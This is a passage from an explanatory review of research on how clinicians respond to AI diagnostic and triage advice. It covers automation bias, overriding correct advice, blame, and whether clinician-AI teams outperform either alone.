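One possible remedy is to teach clinicians that AI makes mistakes. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians with such training in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with conventional resources and suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, which they could ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

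NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participating physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, both in the group given error-free suggestions and in the group given some wrong ones. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the error-free group and 73.3% in the other, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

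Both groups received good suggestions in three of the six cases behind these averages. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap in the other three would have been about twice as large, and the leading diagnosis would have been right in roughly 62% of the cases with wrong suggestions.

However, the comparison group received correct suggestions and there was no group without access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how much of the 14-point difference came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from correct advice helping. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that every participant had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that training did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, but not whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

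*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 50 general practitioners (GPs) in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Most GPs are not skin specialists, so this figure may partly reflect how many could have made the diagnosis alone.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

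Clinicians in these experiments had to spot an error from a single case. In practice, they might discover it over time as they see how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this possibility with 223 working physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

Each physician treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give the drug to each patient and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and had no effect in either group in the second. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

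| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
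| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The false labels would have harmed patients in the first experiment. On average, physicians gave the drug to about ten fewer of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive. Without it, each of those ten patients' chance of recovery fell by 50 percentage points, so about five fewer recovered.

It was reasonable to believe the labels at first, since the physicians had no other information about the patients. But physicians who acted on the labels got less evidence against them. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients fare without the drug. Vinas and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias may have contributed, because people gave the drug to patients they expected it to help and mostly saw what happened to those patients.

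A shortage of evidence is a weaker explanation for the second experiment. The average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, which allowed a fair comparison, and about 70% recovered with or without the drug. Physicians still gave the useless drug an average rating of 47 for this group. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality. When most patients recover after a treatment, people tend to credit the treatment, even if the same proportion recover without it.

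That illusion can occur without an AI, so only part of the error in the second experiment is due to the labels. The labels account for the difference between the ratings for the two patient groups, which was 18.5 points in the first experiment and 20.4 in the second. In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating for the "less sensitive" group was almost exactly right, but they overrated the drug in the patients the AI had recommended it for.

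Physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who had more positive attitudes to AI in general, did not follow the labels noticeably more, contrary to what Vinas and colleagues had expected. Participants in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average after 60 patients whose outcomes contradicted the labels.

The task was much simpler than medical practice. The physicians came from an online panel and reported their own profession. The label was all they knew about each patient, so they could not look for a medical reason to doubt it, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues think many participants probably assumed it was validated. They also note that most physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is usually sensible.

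### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that results like these show the ordinary effect of wrong information, which can mislead a physician whatever its source. A referral letter that names the wrong disease might mislead a physician as much as a chatbot's wrong answer. If so, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what the experiments found, and training that focuses on the weaknesses of AI may not fix the underlying problem.

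Researchers can test the objection by giving clinicians the same wrong advice under different labels. One group believes that it comes from an AI, another that it comes from a human expert, and a third receives no advice. The total harm from wrong AI advice then has two parts:

*harm from wrong information = accuracy without advice − accuracy with wrong advice labelled human*

*additional harm from automation = accuracy with wrong advice labelled human − accuracy with wrong advice labelled AI*

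Suppose clinicians are right in 75% of cases when working alone, 50% when given wrong advice labelled as a colleague's, and 45% when the same advice is labelled as an AI's. Of the 30 percentage points lost with the AI label, 25 are the ordinary effect of wrong information and 5 are due to automation. If accuracy is the same under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right about that task. Neither Dratsch nor Qazi included advice labelled as human, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

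In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them, to diagnose eight patients each. For each patient, participants saw an X-ray, a short description and a piece of advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

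Physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, whichever label it carried. The difference was about 40 percentage points for radiologists and about 38 for the other physicians. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, but the estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with a difference of ten points between the labels.

Radiologists rated the quality of the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they were still misled when it was wrong. The other physicians rated it about equally under both labels. Gaube and colleagues concluded that participants generally tended to agree with advice, and suggested that physicians may anchor on a proposed diagnosis and then look for features that confirm it.

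Gaube and colleagues also describe some physicians as "susceptible" because they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. This was true of 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians, while 28% and 17%, respectively, got every such case right. Each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so luck could produce similar figures even if physicians within each group were equally susceptible. The figures imply that radiologists were right in about half of these cases. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance each time, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right by luck. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39% and 14%, also close to the real figures. This may be why none of the personal characteristics the study measured predicted who was susceptible.

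The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the mistakes physicians would have made anyway. The comparison between labels is fair because everyone saw the same kinds of cases and advice. The experiment therefore supports the objection that the source of the advice matters little, but it doesn't establish the size of the overall harm.

Other studies mostly support the view that people are not more likely to follow advice because it is automated. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc outside medicine, in which participants saw a numeric prediction that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were not more likely to follow the algorithm in any of the experiments, and in the third, whose participants were civil servants, they were less likely to. Similarly, in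 the two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, participants accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a person.

The experiments by Vinas and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that people can make this mistake without being explicitly told that AI is involved. They repeated earlier work with anonymous internet users, whose instructions had not explicitly described the classification as AI-based. Those users also believed the false labels and failed to learn from the outcomes. This is not a clean test, because the two sets of experiments differed in their participants as well as in the description.

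Nagendran and colleagues got a seemingly different result when they asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctors saw either no extra information, what other doctors had prescribed, or an AI's suggestion with or without an explanation. The fluid dose shifted by 70 ml per hour when they saw other doctors' prescriptions and by 90 ml per hour when they saw the AI's suggestion, compared with no extra information. Only the shift with the AI was statistically significant.

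This does not show that doctors defer more to AI. The peers' doses were real prescriptions and differed from the AI's doses, so the doctors responded to different advice as well as a different source. Nagendran and colleagues say that their peer condition is not directly comparable with the labels in Gaube's work. There was also no known correct dose, so a larger shift could have been an improvement.

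Labels may matter more when the advice is right. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a later experiment in which all the advice was correct. Physicians were most accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI and came with marks on the X-ray. They also rated advice with an AI label more highly than advice with a human label, whereas radiologists in the earlier experiment did the opposite. Because nobody received wrong advice, the experiment does not show whether an AI label makes errors more persuasive.

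Wrong suggestions from humans do not always lower accuracy either. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022, *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*) gave medical interns six fictional referral letters from GPs. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a plausible but wrong one, and two suggested none. The 39 interns in the main analysis had an average accuracy score of 0.51 with a wrong suggestion, 0.57 with a right one and 0.46 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant.

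The suggestions did narrow the interns' thinking, from an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses without a suggestion to 1.42 with a wrong one. Staal and colleagues think that inexperienced doctors may reason more deliberately and notice conflicting information. They also cite earlier experiments in which wrong clinical information misled physicians. Their own study had two cases per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is still a reason not to assume that every wrong suggestion, whatever its source, produces a drop like the one in Dratsch's experiment.

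The objection is therefore persuasive about the cause but much less so about the danger. A missed fracture harms the patient just as much even if a colleague's mistake would also have misled the doctor. Experiments that change only the label on the advice also leave out differences in how people and software deliver it. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually review a case before they consult a colleague, and can then discuss it and hear how sure the colleague is. Software may show its answer before the physician has reviewed the case, with no opportunity for discussion. It can also repeat the same error for every similar patient in every hospital that uses it. None of the label experiments set out to compare an AI that fails to flag a problem with a colleague who does the same, so the objection remains largely untested for errors of omission.

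### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

The advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than most hospitals would accept. It was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment, for a quarter of the X-rays in Gaube's and for half of the cases in one group of Qazi's trial. The loss in a hospital depends on its own software's error rate as well as on how clinicians respond to each error:

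*accuracy lost through wrong advice = share of cases where the AI is wrong × drop in accuracy in those cases*

The readers in Taib's study found 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. If the same drop applied to software that misses 30 of every 100 cancers, readers would overlook about ten cancers they would have found alone. With software that misses five, they would overlook one or two. Correct prompts could help them find more extra cancers than they lose this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the completed MASAI trial of breast screening, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading. Any errors of omission that the software caused were therefore too few to cancel its benefits.

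The 25% or 30% error rates planted in simulated systems are far too high for mammography software, but some real tools that clinicians have used are wrong about as often, or more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. About 88% of the model's alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, researchers from Stanford and Harvard tested 31 language models on 100 real primary care consultation cases. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40. The results date from January 2026, so newer models may well do better.

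The rate of planted errors might also change how clinicians respond to each one. People who notice several mistakes in a short session will probably become more careful, as the falling trust ratings in Choudhury's experiment suggest. In a hospital, a long run of good advice could make clinicians less watchful and more likely to miss a rare error. Experiments with many errors would then overestimate how often clinicians get wrong advice but underestimate how likely they are to accept it.

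van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, tested part of this idea. Thirty-eight residents judged suggested diagnoses for eight written cases. Half of them saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected residents to accept more wrong suggestions after a series of correct ones, but the two groups' scores were equal. Four correct suggestions are a very short series, though. A radiologist may see hundreds before the software makes a serious mistake, and no experiment that lasts an hour can reproduce that.

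Researchers also choose which cases the AI gets wrong. Gaube's set included X-rays with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where physicians are known to miss it, and wrong advice was especially damaging for two such cases. If real software fails mainly on images that clinicians would misread anyway, its advice can turn few correct answers into errors. If it fails on images that clinicians find easy, it can mislead them in more cases, but they are also more likely to notice the error. The mix of patients can matter too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with an unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for calling an image abnormal.

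Wrong automated advice has also misled clinicians outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots. They rejected a larger share of the errors than radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment, but the comparison is rough because a clinician can check a heart rhythm directly on the tracing, while a BI-RADS category takes more judgement.

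## Challenging advice, and rejecting advice that was right

Clinicians who rejected a computer's wrong reading of an electrocardiogram could check it against the tracing. Rejecting advice is useful only if the decision depends on evidence such as the tracing, because a doctor who rejected every computer reading would catch all the errors but also lose the correct readings.

### What counts as a challenge

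A clinician challenges advice appropriately when she checks it against independent evidence and overrides it only if the check gives her a reason. Evidence is independent if it did not already go into the advice. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the evidence is in patients with the disease as in patients without it. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then sees an alert that is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in others. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. She examines him and finds him awake, warm and comfortable. If those findings are four times as common in patients without sepsis, the odds fall back to 1 to 4, and she has a reason to hold off treatment.

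If she had done no more than reread the blood pressure that the software used to calculate the alert, she might have caught a typing error. If there was no error, she would have learned nothing new, and lowering her estimate because the blood pressure was normal would have counted the same fact twice.

Much of what hospitals count as overriding is not a considered decision to reject advice. In reflexive rejection, a clinician turns advice down without checking it, perhaps because it came from a computer. In alert dismissal, she closes a message to get on with her work and may not have read it. In silent disregard, she doesn't respond, and decides as she would have without the score. A log of overridden alerts records the first two in the same way as a considered override, and doesn't record silent disregard.

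An appropriate challenge can still count as under-reliance by the outcome standard, for example if the patient who looked well turns out to have sepsis.

### What clinicians do when they disagree

*Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of AI that works from recorded data such as laboratory results, excluding tools for images and text. The AI's advice seldom replaced a clinician's own view. Most often, it raised or lowered clinicians' confidence in a view they already held, an effect the review found in 13 of the studies. One heart specialist said a tool had not changed the decision, "but the basis is much better".

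In a few cases clinicians disregarded the advice completely, some for better reasons than others. The most common reason, found in five studies, was that the advice differed a lot from their own assessment. On its own, that difference doesn't justify rejecting the advice. A clinician who discards advice whenever it differs from her opinion can use it only for reassurance.

Clinicians in four studies objected that the system had missed important context. This is a much better reason, because they had evidence the system lacked. An intensive care physician expected to pick up one or two pieces of "better-quality data" at the bedside. A member of a rapid response team described staff entering a temperature of 20 degrees by mistake, which the software would treat as an emergency.

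Clinicians who disagreed with the AI also asked colleagues, searched the patient's record, examined the patient again, ordered tests or watched the patient more closely, steps they might otherwise have skipped. Parsons and colleagues point out that these steps, not the AI output itself, then informed the decision.

The interviews also show clinicians silently ignoring advice. An emergency physician said of a sepsis score that "most of us ignore it", because it had not helped them decide what to do next. Ignoring a score nobody can act on is reasonable, but staff who have stopped looking at it will also miss the times when it is right.

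Early warnings are especially hard to challenge well. A nurse who relayed alerts from Sepsis Watch, a prediction tool, said that emergency doctors would not treat patients whose vital signs were stable. The doctors did check the alerts against the patient's condition, but the tool is supposed to give warning before vital signs change, so stable ones are only weak evidence that an alert is wrong. The doctors also had some reason to be cautious, because treating a patient who isn't ill can do harm.

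One researcher coded the findings, and the review mixes tools in daily use with prototypes. The number of studies that report a behaviour is also weak evidence of how often clinicians behave that way.

One of the 21 studies looked closely at partial disagreement. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to make treatment decisions for four real patients with sepsis from a research database. For both fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, the clinicians chose whether to start or increase the treatment, reduce it or leave it unchanged. An AI gave recommendations for three of each clinician's four patients. The researchers looked for moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

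Some participants ignored the AI and some trusted it, but they often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiating. For a 39-year-old woman with diabetes and kidney disease, for example, the AI recommended more fluids and more vasopressor. Most of the senior physicians who assessed her without AI chose more fluids but did not change the vasopressor. A clinician who agreed with them could accept only the AI's advice on fluids.

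Clinicians who accepted the AI's advice did not always trust it. One senior physician was ambivalent about a patient, thought she was probably fine, and decided they could do what the AI recommended. Another rejected a recommended dose of fluid as too small, saying it was "like sprinkling water on her".

These decisions had no known correct answer, so nobody could say which were mistakes. For a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure, the AI recommended more fluids and no change in vasopressor, as did most of the senior physicians who saw her case without AI. The clinician who had treated her did the reverse. Anyone who rejected the AI's advice in favour of the clinician's plan would have disagreed with most of those physicians, but that would not prove under-reliance.

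### Do experienced clinicians check more?

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a program that charts how a patient's predicted risk has changed and lists the factors behind it. The participants were 16 physicians, nurses and trainees in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics. Each assessed five patients with the program and five without.

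Screen recordings of 12 participants gave the researchers a rough measure of checking:

| Action (average frequency) | 9 senior clinicians | 3 junior clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over points on the risk curve | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Moving between past trends and current values | 1.69 | 0.40 |
| Paging through the list of risk factors | 2.04 | 0.93 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues say the seniors tested the program's logic against the data, which they call "adversarial verification". They think the juniors used the program more as a framework for their own analysis.

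This is a lot to conclude from cursor movements. A clinician may rest the cursor on a chart because she doubts the prediction, or because she is having trouble reading a display that several participants found cluttered. The study also reports only three juniors, and there may have been fewer. It defines juniors as having up to five years' experience, but no more than two of the 12 participants it lists fit that definition.

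The accuracy figures come from eight participants at one hospital, with five cases per person in each condition. Seniors got 14 of 25 cases right without the program (56%) and 20 with it (80%), while juniors got 11 of 15 right without it (73%) and 9 with it (60%). Neither change was statistically significant. It is plausible that the people who checked most also gained most, but the study is far too small to establish this.

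Average confidence among all 16 participants rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and in interviews clinicians linked this to being able to check the program's evidence. It is much less clear whether they also became more accurate, and checking would not protect patients from wrong advice if it only made clinicians more confident.

### Who tends to be right in a disagreement

How readily clinicians should override an AI depends on how often they are right when they disagree with it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, gives counts for radiologists at three levels of seniority, from which the percentages below are calculated.

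| | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings with a disagreement | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| AI suspected cancer, radiologist did not: AI right | 157 of 236 (67%) | 215 of 297 (72%) | 502 of 683 (73%) |
| Radiologist suspected cancer, AI did not: AI right | 17 of 83 (20%) | 23 of 83 (28%) | 58 of 155 (37%) |

The AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents, so rejecting its advice would more often be a mistake for juniors. But whether the AI was right depended more on the direction of the disagreement than on seniority. The AI was usually right when it flagged a cancer that the radiologist had not suspected, but the radiologist, even a junior resident, was usually right when she suspected a cancer that the AI had not flagged. A general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore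 be wrong in one of these situations.

These percentages would not hold in routine screening, because the test set contained far more cancers. In the German screening programme, only 19% of the warnings that radiologists accepted were for women who had breast cancer. A radiologist who relied on the Singapore figure of two-thirds would greatly overestimate how often such warnings are right.

### Refused advice in a children's hospital

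In the CLOT trial, clinicians turned down most of the advice they received. Walker, French and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*, randomised 17,427 stays at a Nashville hospital to usual care or an intervention. Every day, a model estimated each patient's risk of developing a blood clot. If the risk reached 2.5% for a patient in the intervention group, a haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) reviewed the record. If a preventive blood thinner seemed safe, she phoned or visited the child's doctors to recommend it.

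The doctors followed 74 of 287 recommendations (25.8%). Clots developed in 77 of 8,717 hospital stays in the intervention group and 58 of 8,710 in the control group, a difference of 2.2 per 1,000 stays (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8). Walker and colleagues think the intervention failed mainly because doctors followed so few of the recommendations.

Their figures make this unlikely. Only nine clots developed in the 213 stays where doctors refused the advice. If doctors had accepted every recommendation and the drug had prevented all nine, the intervention group would still have had 68 clots, ten more than the control group. Of the 71 patients in the intervention group who had a clot and a predicted risk of at least 2.5%, 55 had no recommendation for doctors to refuse, either because nobody had reviewed their records (the team did not work at weekends or on holidays) or because the reviewers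 had judged a blood thinner unsuitable.

The trial doesn't show that following the advice helped the children whose doctors accepted it:

| Patients at elevated risk | Stays | Clots | Odds of a clot compared with the control group, adjusted for predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 932 | 50 (5.4%) | 1 |
| Recommendation refused | 213 | 9 (4.2%) | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.67) |
| Recommendation followed | 74 | 7 (9.5%) | 1.58 (0.62 to 3.50) |

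The trial does not show that the blood thinner caused clots, because doctors probably accepted the advice more often for sicker children, and the model's risk figure may not capture everything the doctors saw. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include a useful benefit from treatment. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the refusals harmed anyone, but it cannot rule out harm.

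Several of the doctors' reasons fit the definition of appropriate challenge. Some children were about to go home. Others would probably have their central line, a large-vein catheter that can cause clots, removed within a day. In other cases a different specialist had advised against the drug. Fear of bleeding was a weaker reason, since earlier research had found serious bleeding unlikely. Three of the 74 treated patients had minor bleeding and none had major bleeding, although with so few patients the true rate of major bleeding could be as high as about 4%.

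The 26% acceptance rate is weak evidence that doctors distrusted AI, because they never saw the model's risk figure. The advice they turned down came from a colleague who could discuss the case with them, and some of their refusals may have been medically sound.

### Triage nurses who agreed and nurses who didn't

Research on emergency triage shows more directly whether following the advice would have helped. Taylor and colleagues studied a program at three US emergency departments, where nurses rank arriving patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by members of the same team, describes how the program works. It predicts a patient's risk of needing intensive care or dying in hospital, of needing emergency surgery, and of needing admission. It uses these risks to recommend a level and explains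 its reasons in words, and the nurse can choose a different level.

The study compared 174,648 visits from before and after the program's introduction. Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each recommendation. *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, says that nurses who usually agreed with the program generally outperformed the program alone, while those who often disagreed always did worse than it.

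A nurse who accepts every recommendation will perform exactly as well as the program. The low-agreement nurses would therefore have identified high-risk patients better if they had stopped overriding it. The high-agreement nurses would generally have done worse by accepting everything, because the few recommendations they rejected tended to be wrong.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the high-agreement nurses may have been more skilled to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that agreeing made nurses better at triage. Skilled nurses and a good program will often agree because both are right. A manager who pressed all nurses to agree more might help the weaker ones but prevent the overrides that made the stronger ones better than the software.

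The researchers did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it is unknown whether any were harmed. Intensive care admission, one of the outcomes that defined a high-risk patient, is a decision by hospital staff that the triage level could have influenced. The median stay in the departments fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the program. However, they compared stays over time without randomisation, and some of them work for diagnostics companies.

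### How a visible error affects trust

Clinicians may start rejecting good advice after seeing the system make a mistake. Strong and colleagues cite two studies, an intensive care simulation and a radiography experiment, in which trust fell sharply after clinicians saw errors, even when the system was performing within the expected range.

A single error is usually weak evidence about a program's accuracy. If a radiologist has seen a program get 45 of 50 cases right, one more mistake lowers its record from 90% to 88%. That hardly justifies losing most of her trust in it, unless she had expected it to be perfect.

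Some errors matter more than a count suggests. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the program's written summary named digestive disease as a risk factor for a patient whose record showed none. A chief physician commented that doctors cannot trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. This reaction is sensible, because a program that misreads a plain entry in the record may be misreading others. But clinicians notice the errors that look absurd, and these may not be the dangerous ones. A program whose mistakes all sound plausible could do more harm and still keep its users' trust.

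Seeing the program's reasoning can also make a disagreement productive. Another physician in the study, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, saw that the program gave weight to sodium and a hormone called PTH. She said this "opened up my thinking" and that she would consult the medical literature. She found the reasoning unexpected but medically plausible, so it gave her something to investigate, unlike the error about digestive disease.

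Choudhury's experiment showed that lower trust doesn't necessarily lead people to reject advice. To find out whether an error has made clinicians rely too little on the AI, researchers have to look at how those clinicians respond to later advice that is correct.

### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame gives clinicians a reason to accept advice they would otherwise reject. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had overruled an AI that turned out to be right. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If the jurors were split evenly between these two versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gap is about 11 to 33 points, so the second reading very probably reduced blame.

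The jurors seem to have given credit for checking, which fits the definition of appropriate challenge, but more than half still blamed a radiologist who had looked twice. Jurors also know how the case ended, while the radiologist had to decide without knowing whether the AI's finding was correct or a false alarm.

Clinicians also risk blame when they follow the AI. Strong and colleagues found 13 papers that argued the clinician remains responsible even when AI contributes to a decision. Two papers noted that vendors, developers and the people who design hospital workflows increasingly influence these decisions without sharing the responsibility. Zhu and colleagues call clinicians "liability sinks" when they have to answer for AI errors they could neither understand nor prevent. These are arguments in research papers, not court rulings. The juror experiment's figures for overruling a correct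 AI don't show how harshly jurors would judge a radiologist who followed an incorrect one.

The two risks probably don't cancel out. If a radiologist overrules an AI that marked a tumour, the mark remains as evidence against her. If the AI marks nothing and she misses the tumour too, her lawyer can argue that it was hard to see. A radiologist who mainly wants to avoid blame would then accept every mark, and patients would have unnecessary tests. Radiologists evidently don't all behave this way, since those in the German screening study rejected more than half of the warnings they saw.

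Senior clinicians in the AICare study took 132 seconds per case with the program and 114 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it would fit with clinicians taking time to check the output. A hospital that buys software to save time and leaves no time for checking also makes it harder for clinicians to challenge advice appropriately, while they remain responsible for the result.

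### Ways to disagree with a system

A hospital can make it easier for clinicians to challenge advice by letting them override it and give a reason, telling them whom to ask when they disagree with the system, and recording each disagreement. The CLOT team did much of this by hand. Doctors could discuss a recommendation with the haematologist, and the researchers recorded the reason when a doctor refused one. The triage program prompted nurses to record whether they agreed with it before they assigned a level, so Taylor and colleagues could see that frequent disagreement was associated with poor performance.

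Such records are most useful when someone compares them with what happened to the patients. For example, if doctors repeatedly override a sepsis alert after surgery and are right 95% of the time, the hospital could raise the alert's threshold for those patients. If doctors who write "patient looks well" are wrong unusually often, the alert is probably detecting illness before they can see it, and the hospital could tell them so. A count of overrides would not distinguish these situations. When clinicians ignore a score without recording why, the hospital would have to ask them or watch them work.

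Researchers have paid little attention to these tools. Only 11 of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review proposed ways to contest or override AI advice as part of routine use. Six proposed governance frameworks covering matters such as roles and escalation, and six proposed recording when and how AI had influenced a decision. By comparison, 24 recommended explainability. These counts of proposals don't show that any of the measures leads to better decisions.

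An override could discourage busy clinicians from challenging advice if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written justification. If the system offers a list of reasons, they may pick the first one, and the record would not show why they rejected the advice. Asking for a short reason after a random sample of acceptances too could reduce the difference in effort.

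## Whether clinician and AI together do better than either alone

Better ways to override an AI help patients only if clinicians who use the AI make better decisions. To find out whether they do, researchers need to measure how well clinicians alone, the AI alone, and the two together perform on the same kind of cases.

### Two standards of success

Improvement over the clinician means that clinicians decide better with the AI than without it. Complementarity is stricter, because it requires the two together to do better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls complementarity "strong synergy" and uses "weak synergy" for combinations that beat only one of the two.

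The right standard for judging a clinician-AI team depends on what else a hospital could do. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, partly because regulators require human oversight. If a hospital may not let software decide alone, it cannot replace the team with the software, however well the software performs by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this, but point out that most people who praise human-AI teams expect them to outperform both the human and the AI, since otherwise one could just use the better of the two.

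### What it takes to beat both

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the clinician alone was right in 70 cases and the AI in 80, and both were right in 60. If the clinician changes her mind only when the two disagree, then:

*right answers together = 60 + answers gained where only the AI was right + answers kept where only the clinician was right*

She improves on her own 70 if the last two terms add up to more than 10, and she also beats the AI's 80 if they add up to more than 20. Clinician A gained 12 and kept 6, for a total of 18, so she improved by eight points but would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

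When a clinician accepts the AI's answer, she scores the same as the AI on that case. Each right override puts her total one case above the AI's, and each wrong one cancels that gain. So the clinician and AI together beat the AI alone only if more than half of her overrides are right, excluding cases where both are wrong. Clinician A overrode the AI 14 times and was right six times.

Over-reliance cannot make the pair do worse than the AI alone, because a clinician who accepts wrong advice only repeats the AI's mistake. She misses the chance to correct it and may do worse than she would have without the AI, but the pair can do worse than the AI only if she rejects correct advice.

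A better AI makes the condition harder to meet. Throughout the table, the clinician working alone gets 70 cases right, while the AI improves from 80 to 95. The better AI also gets most of the cases right that previously only the clinician did.

| | AI right in 80 | AI right in 90 | AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 66 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 24 | 27 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
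| Neither right | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Right choices needed to beat the AI | 21 of 30 disagreements | 25 of 28 | 28 of 29 |
| Score if she accepts 60% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice | 78 | 83 | 85 |

With the same habits, the clinician's gain over working alone grows from 8 points to 15, and her shortfall against the AI grows from 2 points to 10. One study can therefore show that a clinician improves greatly with AI but still does clearly worse than the AI alone. With the best AI in the table, a clinician who rejects 10% of the right advice loses 2.7 correct answers, more than the two she could gain by catching all the AI's mistakes.

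The same check can be applied to real data from the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. In 219 decisions, either the physician or the system was right, but not both. The physicians' final answer was right in 141 of these. They would have been right in 48 if they had never changed their minds, and in 171 if they had always followed the system. This is a big improvement over the physicians alone, but it is not complementarity, because the system alone did better still.

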